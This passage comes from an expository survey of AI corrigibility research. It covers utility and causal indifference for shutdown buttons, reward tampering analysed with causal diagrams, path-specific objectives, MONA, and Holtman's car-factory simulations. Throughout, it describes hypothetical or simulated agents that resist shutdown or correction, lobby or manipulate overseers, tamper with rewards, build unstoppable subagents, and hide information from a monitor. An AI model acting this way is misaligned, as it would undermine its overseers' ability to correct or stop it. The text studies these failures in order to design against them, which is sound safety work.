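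The example with the coin and the arm is harmless, but the same reasoning makes terrible gambles look good to the agent. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in ten million chance of winning a million. The ticket loses 0.9 on average, but if the agent also arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the ticket loses, it values the ticket at 999,999. An agent that cannot reach its own button could commit to doing damage whenever a gamble turns out badly, so that the programmers press the button. And if the programmers tend to shut the agent down after events that score highly under U_N, the agent has a reason to change the programmers.

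### Repairs and the bets they accept

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, keeps the compensation but bases it on a different event. The shutdown signal passes through a random device that very occasionally blocks it. After a press, the agent's compensation is what it would have expected under U_N if the device had blocked the signal. In the coin example, the arm sends a signal only on tails, and the agent gets 0 if that signal is blocked. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching. This works only if the agent cannot influence the device.

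But the agent now acts as if the device will always block the signal. Suppose the device actually blocks it one time in a million. The agent could make sure somebody presses the button, then offer a bet in which it receives 1,000 if the device blocks the signal and pays 100 if it doesn't. The agent values this bet at 1,000 but will almost certainly lose 100.

The two 2015 papers appear to disagree about whether this version also fixes the problem of unstoppable subagents. Soares and colleagues write that it does. Armstrong, who worked on both papers, acknowledges in the other that the agent would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain now, and might build subagents that cannot update their values. Armstrong's view seems more accurate, since the agent in his theorem maximises its current objective right up to the switch.

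Another approach gives the cases with and without a press fixed weights, whatever the actual probability of a press. Arbital considers an agent that maximises 0.75 × E[U_N | no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press]. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every case without a press, and those cases have 75% of the weight, so the agent behaves as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%.

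These failures come from conditioning, which treats the absence of a press as evidence about everything else. Soares and colleagues suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might help. One option is a causal intervention, written do(no press), which means imagining that something from outside leaves the button unpressed without changing anything that came before. You can infer that the coin landed heads if you learn that the arm did not press the button, but not if you only imagine that it failed to, so E[U_N | do(no press)] is 5 whether or not the agent builds the arm.

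Commenters worked on this idea beneath *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014), a post that Nate Soares published under a username. One commenter proposed a formula, and Soares rewrote it using interventions. The agent's utility is:

- U_N + E[U_S | do(press)] if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)] if somebody does.

Soares thought this had all five properties, but he wasn't confident. His version of the formula seems to leave some incentive to manage the news, because the agent averages over the coin toss even after seeing the result. With the arm, the U_N part is worth 10 on heads and 5 on tails, averaging 7.5, while watching is worth 5. The commenter's original formula avoids this by using the actual result of the toss.

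Armstrong found that the agent is also open to a form of blackmail. Suppose a press is certain, and somebody offers the agent a deal where it gives up 1 unit of U_N and gets 2 back if there is no press. If the 2 units depend on what the humans physically do, the agent can correctly reject the deal. But if they depend on the same variable that the formula changes, the agent calculates −1 + 2 = 1, accepts, and loses 1. Soares agreed that this was a flaw, and called the obvious fix, having the agent act as if nobody else could observe that variable, "horribly hacky".

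*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a version that uses a hidden mechanism to imitate the interventions. The mechanism sometimes jams the button and sometimes presses it, each with the same small probability. The agent's utility counts only these occasions, when pushing or guarding the button makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to do either.

However, the agent treats the button's state as unrelated to whether anybody tried to press it, so it accepts bad bets. It also cares about what happens after the button jams. If people press the jammed button and nothing happens, they may try to stop the agent with bombs, so the agent has a reason to manipulate them to prevent this. This is displacement, because the incentive to avoid shutdown has moved from the button to the bombs.

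### What causal indifference restores

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare several of these proposals in one framework. Causal indifference, which they attribute to work by Jessica Taylor in 2016, has the agent choose the overall plan that maximises

E[U_N | do(no shutdown request)] + E[U_S | do(shutdown request)].

This formula always counts both cases, so the agent gains nothing by making a request more or less likely. Building the arm in the coin example therefore gains it nothing. Unlike the 2015 formula, this one also gives the agent a reason to prepare for a request. Unstoppable machines are now worth 10 − 1,000 = −990, while stoppable ones are worth 9.99 + 0 = 9.99, so the agent builds the stoppable ones.

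Carey and Everitt judge the proposals against a standard they call "shutdown instructability", which has three parts:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human asks.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks whenever, given what they know, shutting down would be better than letting the agent continue.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

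An agent meeting this standard provably has an expected value to the human of at least zero, the neutral baseline. Causal indifference meets the standard if an obedient plan exists and if the plans it favours happen to be cautious and keep the human vigilant. The second condition is a strong assumption, because the formula does not reward the agent for keeping the human informed.

In one of their examples, the human is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and asks for it exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them. The agent's normal objective happens to score higher if it manipulates them. Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the agent manipulates the human and then obeys whatever request it receives. The human sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they would have wanted, and their expected utility is −1/4. The agent manipulates the human to score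 higher on its normal objective, not to avoid shutdown, and neither method gives it a reason to refrain.

Carey and Everitt also offer an algorithm that treats the three requirements as strict constraints and works whenever some plan satisfies them. But two of the requirements, vigilance and caution, depend on what the human really values. If designers could specify those values, they could build an agent to maximise them instead.

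### Indifference conflicts with sensible betting

So many variants accept bad bets that one might suspect a general reason. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, an online post, provides one. It considers an agent with a utility function U that should be indifferent to some event, such as its own shutdown, and sets two conditions:

- **Weak indifference:** if one action has higher expected utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.
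- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.

The post shows that no agent can always meet both conditions without having circular preferences. In its example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender. He charges a little extra to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. In the table, the first letter of each option is the courier's destination and the second is the side the agent bets on.

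| Option | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| NS | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The agent is supposed to be indifferent to who wins. Sane betting requires it to prefer NS to NN, and SN to SS, because each pair has the same odds but different expected utilities. Weak indifference requires it to prefer SS to NS, and NN to SN, because the preferred option is better by 0.1 whichever side wins. The agent's preferences therefore form a circle: it prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. A similar example can be constructed for any utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes.

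The 2015 formula satisfies indifference, so an agent that uses it must accept some bad bets on whether the button will be pressed. In the post's example, an agent that wants paperclips would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is almost certain.

This result covers every agent whose preferences are not circular, whereas the theorems in *Corrigibility* concern particular formulas. It still leaves open whether the shutdown problem has a solution, because a designer could give up one of the conditions. The post recommends looking for agents that violate the conditions in limited, predictable ways.

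A commenter argued that designers should not want sane betting. Suppose an AI system can raise human intelligence either through careful research or by releasing a virus that also makes people love the system. The chance that people press the shutdown button is close to zero in both cases, but the virus works sooner, so sane betting favours it. This is a good objection because sane betting depends only on how likely a press is, not on why, and the virus keeps the chance low by changing the people who would press the button.

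### The claim that a known adjustment is enough

In 2025, a commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argued that utility indifference with a known adjustment fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between objectives without giving it an incentive to control the switch. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If somebody presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10 to make up for arriving 10 minutes later.

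The important change is that the calculation uses Bob's actual situation when the button is pressed. If he has already lost an hour to traffic, pressing the button will not get it back. Likewise, in the coin example, a press after tails would leave the agent with 0, so it would have no reason to build the arm. Within the toy model, the commenter seems right about the narrow problem.

But the adjustment does not make Bob prepare for a change of destination. The commenter points out that he would not spend even one extra second on a route that passes close to both landmarks. For the same reason, an agent like Bob would not give up anything to make its machinery stoppable, so Theorem 6 still applies. Bob would also take bad bets on the button. Suppose he is offered a bet that wins him £1 if nobody presses it and loses him £1,000 if somebody does. If the compensation covers everything he cares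 about, as it would for an AI system with a single utility function, he will accept even when a press is nearly certain. The adjustment therefore solves a smaller problem than the one Soares and colleagues set, which includes keeping subagents stoppable.

### Removing the search for loopholes

Soares and colleagues also explain why they did not simply add penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button or building agents without buttons. An agent that expects the programmers to change its objective would still benefit from misleading them, so a penalty for deception would lead it to look for the nearest unblocked strategy.

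They object to this search even if it never succeeds. In their view, building a system that looks for ways to harm its programmers is already a mistake, however confident the programmers are that it will find none. They compare using penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. A good design would give the agent no reason to start searching.

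Utility indifference was an attempt to do this by removing the benefit of controlling the button instead of adding a penalty. However, the agent still searches for whatever scores highest under the new formula, and in the coin example it finds the arm. The diagnosis gives designers a goal but not a way to achieve it.

A commenter on Arbital's entry thought indifference was the wrong kind of remedy. People usually study corrigibility because they think an agent should recognise that it might be mistaken, and the commenter argued that indifference treats only the symptoms of failing to recognise this. Soares and colleagues also said they would ideally like a system that understands it may be flawed, but that nobody was close to formalising this.

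The theorems in *Corrigibility* prove that any agent maximising these particular formulas will have the defects described, even in a world with only three steps, but they do not prove that every formula fails. *Corrigibility* says only that "it seems possible" that no simple combination of U_N and U_S will work, and suggests that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation. Later approaches include Koen Holtman's correction functions, Elliott Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences, agents that actively seek shutdown, and agents that defer to humans because they are uncertain about what humans want.

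## Causal analysis of fixes for reward tampering

People can correct an agent with a shutdown button, but they can also correct its reward function, the program that works out how much reward it earns. A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible, and it may be able to earn reward without doing the task by changing this program or feeding it false information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. The rats became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep. The paper uses causal influence diagrams to work out which incentives remain after each of a series of fixes.

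### How to read the diagrams

A causal influence diagram has squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what the agent is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one thing to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have a reason to influence attendance. Illness affects attendance too, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer cannot use illness to improve the results.

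As with the inspector, influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a path of arrows from a decision to the objective. Everitt and colleagues proved in *Agent Incentives* that, for a single decision, no test that uses only the arrows can rule out more incentives than this one. If there is such a path, some choice of numbers creates an incentive, but the actual numbers may not. For example, attendance might make no difference to the results. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one is present.

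If something affects the objective only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, a medical scan affects a patient's health only by helping the doctor choose a treatment, so the doctor has a reason to get a clearer scan but no reason to falsify it.

Neither rule covers side effects. A factory can pollute a river without gaining anything from the pollution.

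### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues test each fix on the same small gridworld, a map of squares on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward the agent gets at every step for each rock and each diamond in the goal area. The numbers start out wrong, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the numbers. But two other squares flip the numbers when the agent steps on them.

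Suppose, to simplify, that there is one rock and one diamond.

| Setting | Best contents of the goal area | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: rock +1, diamond −1 | Rock | 1 |
| Corrected: rock −1, diamond +1 | Diamond | 1 |
| Tampered: both +1 | Rock and diamond | 2 |

A standard agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. The diagram has a path from the agent's action, through the reward function, to its reward.

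*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a general proof along these lines for an agent that can permanently rewire its reward to a fixed high level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that such an agent would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or undoing the change, since either would end the reward.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

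Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent evaluate possible futures with the reward function it has now. A standard agent at time k maximises the sum over later times t of

R(state at t; reward function at t),

whereas the new agent maximises the sum of

R(state at t; reward function at k).

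This is called current-reward-function optimisation. Flipping the number for diamonds no longer helps the agent, because the current function still counts each future diamond as −1.

However, the agent's later decisions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. If it visits the user, it will go on to collect the diamond, which is worth −1 per step under its current reward function. If it avoids the user, it will collect the rock, which is worth +1 per step. The best policy in the gridworld is therefore to gather rocks and keep away from the user and the flipping squares, so the agent no longer tampers but now protects a mistaken objective.

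This is a second-order loophole. In the simplified example, a standard agent that could not reach the flipping squares would earn 1 per step whether or not it visited the user, so it would have no reason to avoid the user. More generally, a standard agent resists a correction only if it expects to earn less afterwards, whereas the new agent resists because the correction would change what it does.

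*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines these two faults separately, as goal tampering and goal preservation. Its test for tampering caps the value of a future with a new goal at the value of the same future with the old goal. If the cap changes the best action, the goal encourages tampering. In the table, the cap would lower the value of flipping the number for diamonds from 2 to 1, so the agent would gain nothing by flipping it.

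### Ignoring future changes

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong found a way to make agents indifferent to interruption, and the same idea works here. The agent judges the future by its current reward function and plans as if it will use that function for all its later decisions. In fact, it will switch to a new function if somebody installs one. The diagram for this agent has no path from future reward functions to the objective.

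In the gridworld, this agent does what the user wants. It has no reason to flip the numbers or take a detour around the user. It passes the user, who corrects the numbers, and then it gathers diamonds.

The drawback is that the agent has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents either, and would not take even one step to stop a fault from corrupting it. It also does not prepare for corrections. It may take many steps to push rocks into the goal area, then more to clear them out after a correction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more for the agent to guard its reward function or to let the user change it.

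Designers may make this choice without noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two common learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA learns from what the agent actually does next, and some versions of it seem to produce agents that take future changes into account. Q-learning assumes the agent will next do whatever currently looks best and seems to produce agents that ignore future changes.

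### Learning what the user wants

An agent could plan for corrections without resisting them if it treated them as evidence. A "direct learning" agent tries to maximise the reward function the user intended. It does not know that function, so it infers it from what the user says and does. It cannot change what the user intended, so it has nothing to tamper with. In the gridworld, if it knows that the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

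This agent has an incentive to get more information, which is usually good. But it could go too far, for example by forcing the user to answer questions. A standard agent would gain nothing from doing this, so it is another second-order loophole.

The agent also depends on a likelihood model, which gives the probability of each thing the user might say or do under each possible intention. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this model from experience, and the designers have to supply it. Suppose the agent is undecided between rocks and diamonds, and the model assumes that users name the right one 90% of the time. If the user says "rocks", the agent becomes 90% confident in rocks. If the agent frightened the user into saying it, the answer is worthless as evidence, but the agent will be just as confident unless the model accounts for frightened users. Everitt and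 colleagues note that a common model, in which users tend to choose actions that serve their goals, does not describe data the agent has tampered with. A wrong model could also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative, even an order to switch off.

Designers don't have to write this model for a counterfactual agent. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent has learned how the user makes corrections, so it can predict that the user would have set the numbers to reward diamonds. It therefore gathers diamonds, and nothing it does can change what the reward function would have been under the safe policy.

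This works if the user would respond the same way in the real and imagined situations, so that the agent can learn about one from the other. But the agent may ignore real corrections. Suppose it finds a cave full of emeralds, and the user tells it to collect those too. If the agent had stayed beside the user, nobody would have found the cave, so the agent has no reason to follow the new instruction. Like the direct learner, it can still have an incentive to seek information, and both may need a lot of computing power.

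Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by having a learning agent ignore future changes to its own learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function. The agent will not resist, and afterwards it behaves like the simpler agent that ignores future changes.

### Three assumptions

These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function, each of which corresponds to missing arrows in the diagrams.

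| Assumption | Meaning | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | The agent changes it to convince others that it will cooperate |
| Uninformative | The reward function reveals nothing about how the world will develop | The agent changes it to learn from the user's reaction |
| State-based | Reward depends on the state of the world, not on which reward function is installed later | The agent installs whichever function earns the most |

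Everitt and colleagues give the first two of these failures as examples, and the third follows from the definition. The agent that ignores future changes needs only the private and state-based assumptions, because it also plans as if it will never see its future reward functions. The direct learner needs similar assumptions about the data the user provides.

An obvious patch would backfire because it breaks the state-based assumption. Suppose the designers notice that their agent avoids the user, and they add a reward for each correction it accepts. The agent's reward now depends on changes to its reward function, which adds a new path to the diagram. If the bonus is large enough, the agent has a reason to get corrected repeatedly, like the agent in the three-step model whose payoff for shutdown was too high.

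Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not fully hold in practice. The privacy assumption seems especially likely to fail, because people who can inspect an agent's reward function may treat the agent differently depending on what they find.

### False information

An agent can leave its reward function unchanged and feed it false information. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four squares at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. One square on the map sticks a picture of a diamond to the agent's camera. The best policy for a standard agent is to cover its whole view with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area.

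One fix is to calculate the reward from everything the agent has seen and done. The designers could then reward the agent only for taking the right steps, which in this gridworld means going up, going right and stopping. This works in theory, but anyone who could write such a reward function could usually program the steps directly.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical fix, which is to base the reward on what the agent believes. An agent that has stuck a picture of a diamond to its camera can work out that the diamond isn't real. But the reward now depends on the agent's model of the world as well as its reward function. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and the old reward function would then reward the opposite outcome. An agent that takes this into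 account has a reason to resist retraining, or to alter its reward function to match.

An agent that ignores future changes to its model does not have this incentive. However, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may look for beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has completed the task.

The combined design in Everitt and colleagues' paper bases rewards on beliefs and ignores future changes to both the reward function and the model. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent built this way has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or the information going into it, so by the standard set out earlier, tampering is closed by design. The result does not guarantee a good reward function, and an agent rewarded for gathering rocks will gather them until somebody corrects it.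 Everitt and colleagues left practical algorithms and testing to later work.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows that several of these fixes are versions of one method. The designers identify a "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent then judges each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part developed as it would have after some default action. In current-reward-function optimisation, the delicate part is the reward function, which the agent assumes will stay the same. The counterfactual agent assumes that the delicate part develops as it would under the safe policy. Causal indifference treats the shutdown button in a similar way.

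In a simple test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay put, so it sees no gain from pushing. It takes the long path instead. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

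The method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that an agent is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by simulating a system that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even choosing articles at random changed preferences somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the earlier fixes also rely implicitly on stability. They suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward function that designers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand competing pressures. But the assumption would fail if, for example, the content that a user finds most interesting also happened to radicalise them.

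Path-specific objectives are also hard to calculate. Designers have to draw the causal diagram and decide which parts of the state count as delicate. When the agent makes more than one decision, they cannot measure the effects along each path by experiment alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions.

### When two variables move together

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) made a more serious criticism in *Counterfactual control incentives*. They examined a fix in which a system that recommends posts maximises the clicks it would expect if users kept their original opinions.

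The fix can remove a system's incentive to change users' opinions, though in one commenter's example it also cuts clicks by about half. A website suggests five posts in a row, and a user who ignores a suggestion leaves. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each post about cats. The chance for a first post about pandas is only 40%, but anyone who reads it becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on the other four. Five panda posts therefore get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. A system that ignores the change of opinion calculates only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it chooses cats.

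Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game whose system chooses opponents for new players and profits when they buy weapons. An expensive mace is only as good as a longsword, but beginners who lose to somebody with the mace overrate it and buy one. To stop the system from exploiting this, the designers have it predict purchases as if beginners' opinions of the weapons had not changed. But losing to a mace also teaches beginners how to use one. This knowledge always appears together with the inflated opinion in the system's data, so the data don't show which of them leads beginners to buy maces. If the system attributes the sales to knowledge, the fix has no effect, and the system will keep matching beginners with opponents who carry maces.

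In a reply, the developers of the diagrams agreed that removing an incentive to control something does not protect it from side effects. They had started calling the concept an "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong responded that the problem was worse than a side effect, because the system can learn to act exactly as if it were manipulating people on purpose. This seems right, because the diagram's guarantee applies to an agent that calculates the counterfactual correctly, and the agent can't learn how to do that from the data here.

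A commenter suggested treating the beginner's knowledge as delicate too. Designers could do the same for every other variable that varies with opinion, but each addition makes the system worse at its job. The commenter noted that if the aim is to weaken the system, choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

### Shortening the agent's horizon

Designers can also remove paths by limiting how far ahead the agent optimises. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an alternative to patching, which works only when the overseer can detect the bad behaviour. At each step, the agent receives the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, and training maximises the total for that step alone. The diagram has no path from an action to later rewards, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that would increase them.

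In one experiment, an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the task ended when a camera detected this. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box so they could push both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended.

Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's estimate, since that affects its reward for the current step. The estimate also must not depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that summarised loan applications and was meant to omit the applicant's nationality. When approval came from running a frozen model on the summary and scoring the resulting decision, the summarising model learned to convey nationality through tone. MONA may also reduce performance, because agents will not learn good strategies that their overseers fail to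 appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced Move 37, a surprising move that helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

### Regress or choice?

Early in this sequence, fixing one problem seems to create another. Having the agent judge the future by its current reward function removed a reason to change that function but gave the agent a reason to defend it. The next fix, however, changed how the agent plans so that it no longer gained anything by avoiding the user, rather than penalising it for doing so.

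Some of the remaining problems arise because the agent lacks good incentives, such as a reason to guard against accidents. Designers can partly make up for this, for instance by keeping backups of the reward function. If they need an agent that prepares for corrections, they can choose one that learns, and accept that it may seek information too aggressively or ignore a real correction. Each option has drawbacks, but choosing one does not start another round of patches.

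The fixes create new things to tamper with, including the learning process and the agent's model of the world. In Sanchirico's regress, punishing each layer of concealment gave offenders a reason to add another. With reward tampering, the same remedy works at every layer, because the agent can judge the future by the current version of each component and ignore later changes. The sequence can therefore end if the assumptions hold.

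If the diagram is incomplete, designers can again end up closing one loophole after another. In the mobile game, treating opinions as delicate left a second channel open, and closing that channel could leave a third. This is displacement, since the incentive to sell maces was there all along. Designers cannot tell from the diagram whether they have found every channel. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis "descriptive" because it starts from a given causal graph. The paper proposes measuring whether an installed incentive changes an agent's behaviour.

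*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues for treating instrumental goals as structural features to manage instead of failures to eliminate. That view seems too pessimistic about tampering with the reward function, because the combined design does eliminate the incentive in theory. It fits better when a person's opinions need protecting, since an agent can change them without any incentive to do so.

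## Patches added one at a time in simulated worlds

A simulation, unlike a causal diagram, can show whether an incentive is strong enough to change what an agent does. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) added patches one by one to a simulated agent whose goals people can change by pressing a button.

### The car factory

The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, do nothing, or build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying. People prefer petrol cars at first but gradually learn about their drawbacks, and at the end of the sixth step they press a button to stop petrol production. The agent's reward for each petrol car is 2 before they press the button and -2 afterwards. Its reward for each electric car is always 1. Lobbying can make people press the button earlier or later,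 and Holtman varies how much one act of lobbying changes the timing.

The simulated agent knows everything about its world. It predicts the future by running a copy of the simulator, and it picks the actions with the highest total reward, counting the reward at each step 10% less than at the one before. If lobbying increases that total, the agent is certain to lobby. The simulations therefore cannot show whether an agent that had to learn about its world would discover the same trick. They also cannot reveal a loophole that depends on an action Holtman left out.

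An agent with no lobbying power builds petrol cars until the button is pressed and electric cars afterwards. An agent with any lobbying power delays the press, because lobbying once means giving up one petrol car, worth 2, while a full step of delay lets it earn 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. If lobbying once delays the press by two steps, the agent alternates between building and lobbying, and the factory reaches the end of its life before anyone presses the button.

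Holtman first tried changing the reward for electric cars after the button press, with each act of lobbying worth 0.6 of a step. At 1.5 or less per car, the agent lobbied for a later press. At 2.5 or more, it lobbied for an earlier one. It stopped lobbying at exactly 2, so the reward has to be set as precisely as the fixed payoff for shutdown in the three-step model. Designers would have to set it before switching the agent on, because if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about it.

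### A correction that ends the lobbying

Holtman's next patch is a form of utility indifference. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives a single payment:

f_c = (expected reward from carrying on under the old rewards) − (expected reward under the new rewards).

The agent then also earns the new rewards, which cancel the second term, so it gains nothing by moving the press. In the simulations, it stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power.

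Holtman also recreated the example of the coin and the arm from *Corrigibility*. The agent can take a gamble that produces 20 cars on a win and none on a loss, and an arm presses the button after a loss. A normal step produces 10 cars, so the gamble breaks even at a 50% chance of winning. An agent using Holtman's version of the formula in *Corrigibility* gambled even at 30%. The agent with f_c gambled only when the odds were good, because f_c starts from the actual state of the world when the button is pressed, including a lost bet. But it ignored the arm completely, so with good odds it still took an action that could cause a press, which Holtman counts as a failure.

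### Equipment and subagents

In the next simulation, a fault at step 10 will destroy the equipment for making electric cars unless the agent gives up one car at step 3 to prevent it. The unpatched agent gives up the car because it will need the equipment after people press the button. The agent with f_c doesn't, so although it switches to electric cars when people press the button, it loses the equipment a few steps later and then stands idle.

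Losing the equipment lowers the agent's reward after the press, but it raises f_c by the same amount, so the agent's net gain is the one car it saved. This loophole is second-order because without f_c, the agent would have lost far more than it saved.

More generally, the agent plans as if the press will never happen. In one run it interrupts production at step 6 to expand its petrol line, and the press comes before it can use the expansion. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, calls this "bureaucratic blindness". The agent acts like a government agency that keeps approving grants under the current policy until the day the policy changes, even if its staff know that the grants do not work. This is wasteful, but it also keeps the people above the agency in control.

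Holtman's second patch, g_c, deducts 10,000 in any state from which an agent with the post-press rewards could not earn at least 5. The deduction does not depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. An agent with both patches gives up the car and keeps its equipment.

Holtman also let the agent build a second petrol line run by a subagent. For the same price, it could choose a subagent that obeys a stop signal or one that ignores it.

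| Patches | Lobbies to delay the press? | Protects the electric-car equipment? | Subagent it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Stoppable |
| f_c | No | No | Either kind |
| f_c and g_c | No | Yes | Stoppable |
| 90% of f_c | A little | Not tested | Stoppable |

An alternative to g_c is to give the agent only 90% of f_c. Its total after a press is then 90% of what it would have received under the old rewards plus 10% of what it receives under the new ones. The 10% gives the agent some reason to prepare for the press, but also some reason to delay it.

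Neither patch gives the agent a reason to make every subagent stoppable. If a subagent builds only petrol engines, the agent loses no reward for them, because the post-press rewards penalise only complete petrol cars. The agent therefore has no reason to spend resources on a stop function for that subagent. Holtman did not need a simulation to see this, since it follows from how the rewards are defined.

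Designers could penalise the agent for creating subagents that can't be stopped, but they would have to define "subagent" and "stopped" without leaving further loopholes. Holtman imagines the agent starting and subsidising a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. Once someone presses the stop button, the agent should probably end the subsidy. It is less clear whether the agent should disband the club, or stop the members from founding another one with their own money.

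Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer subagents they can redirect, because their plans may change. This seems reasonable for most changes of plan, but the change that matters here is a press of the stop button, and the agent with f_c ignores that possibility. Holtman also suggests that society make sure stoppable components are always the cheapest. This would work for the engine line if the agent bought its parts on the open market.

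### Selling the correction

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function usually has a reason to keep that function. To test how strong this reason is, Holtman added a character, the Bribal Cat, which appears just before step 3 and offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes f_c. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then lobbies to delay the press, as the unpatched agent did. A bribe this small is probably enough because the deal loses little by the original reward function's measure, mainly the one car the agent gives up each time it lobbies. In some runs, the agent foresees the bribe and, before the Cat arrives, starts lobbying for an earlier press.

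Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. Each petrol car is worth 2, so the penalty cancels out 5,000 of them. The agent now refuses a bribe of 5,004 cars and accepts one of 5,006.

In a richer world, this penalty could create new problems. Holtman predicts that the agent would devote a lot of resources to guarding its reward function against remote dangers, such as giant meteorites. The agent would also be easy to threaten. If somebody threatens to alter the reward function unless the agent gives them two cars, it compares a certain loss of 4 with a possible loss of 10,000. It should hand them over even if the threat has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of coming true. Without the penalty, only a much more credible threat would work, so this is a second-order loophole too.

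### The proof and its conditions

Holtman also proved that these patches work in many worlds besides the car factory. The proof covers an agent with f_c and g_c, and its main steps run backwards in time:

1. Once the press is in the past, the agent receives only the new rewards, so it acts like an agent built with those rewards alone.
2. At the moment of the press, it also receives f_c. Its next action cannot change this payment, so it still acts the same way. Its expected total is now what it would have been if it had carried on under the old rewards.
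3. Before the press, every future that contains a press is therefore worth as much to the agent as carrying on. It acts as if nobody will ever press the button.

The proof assumes three conditions:

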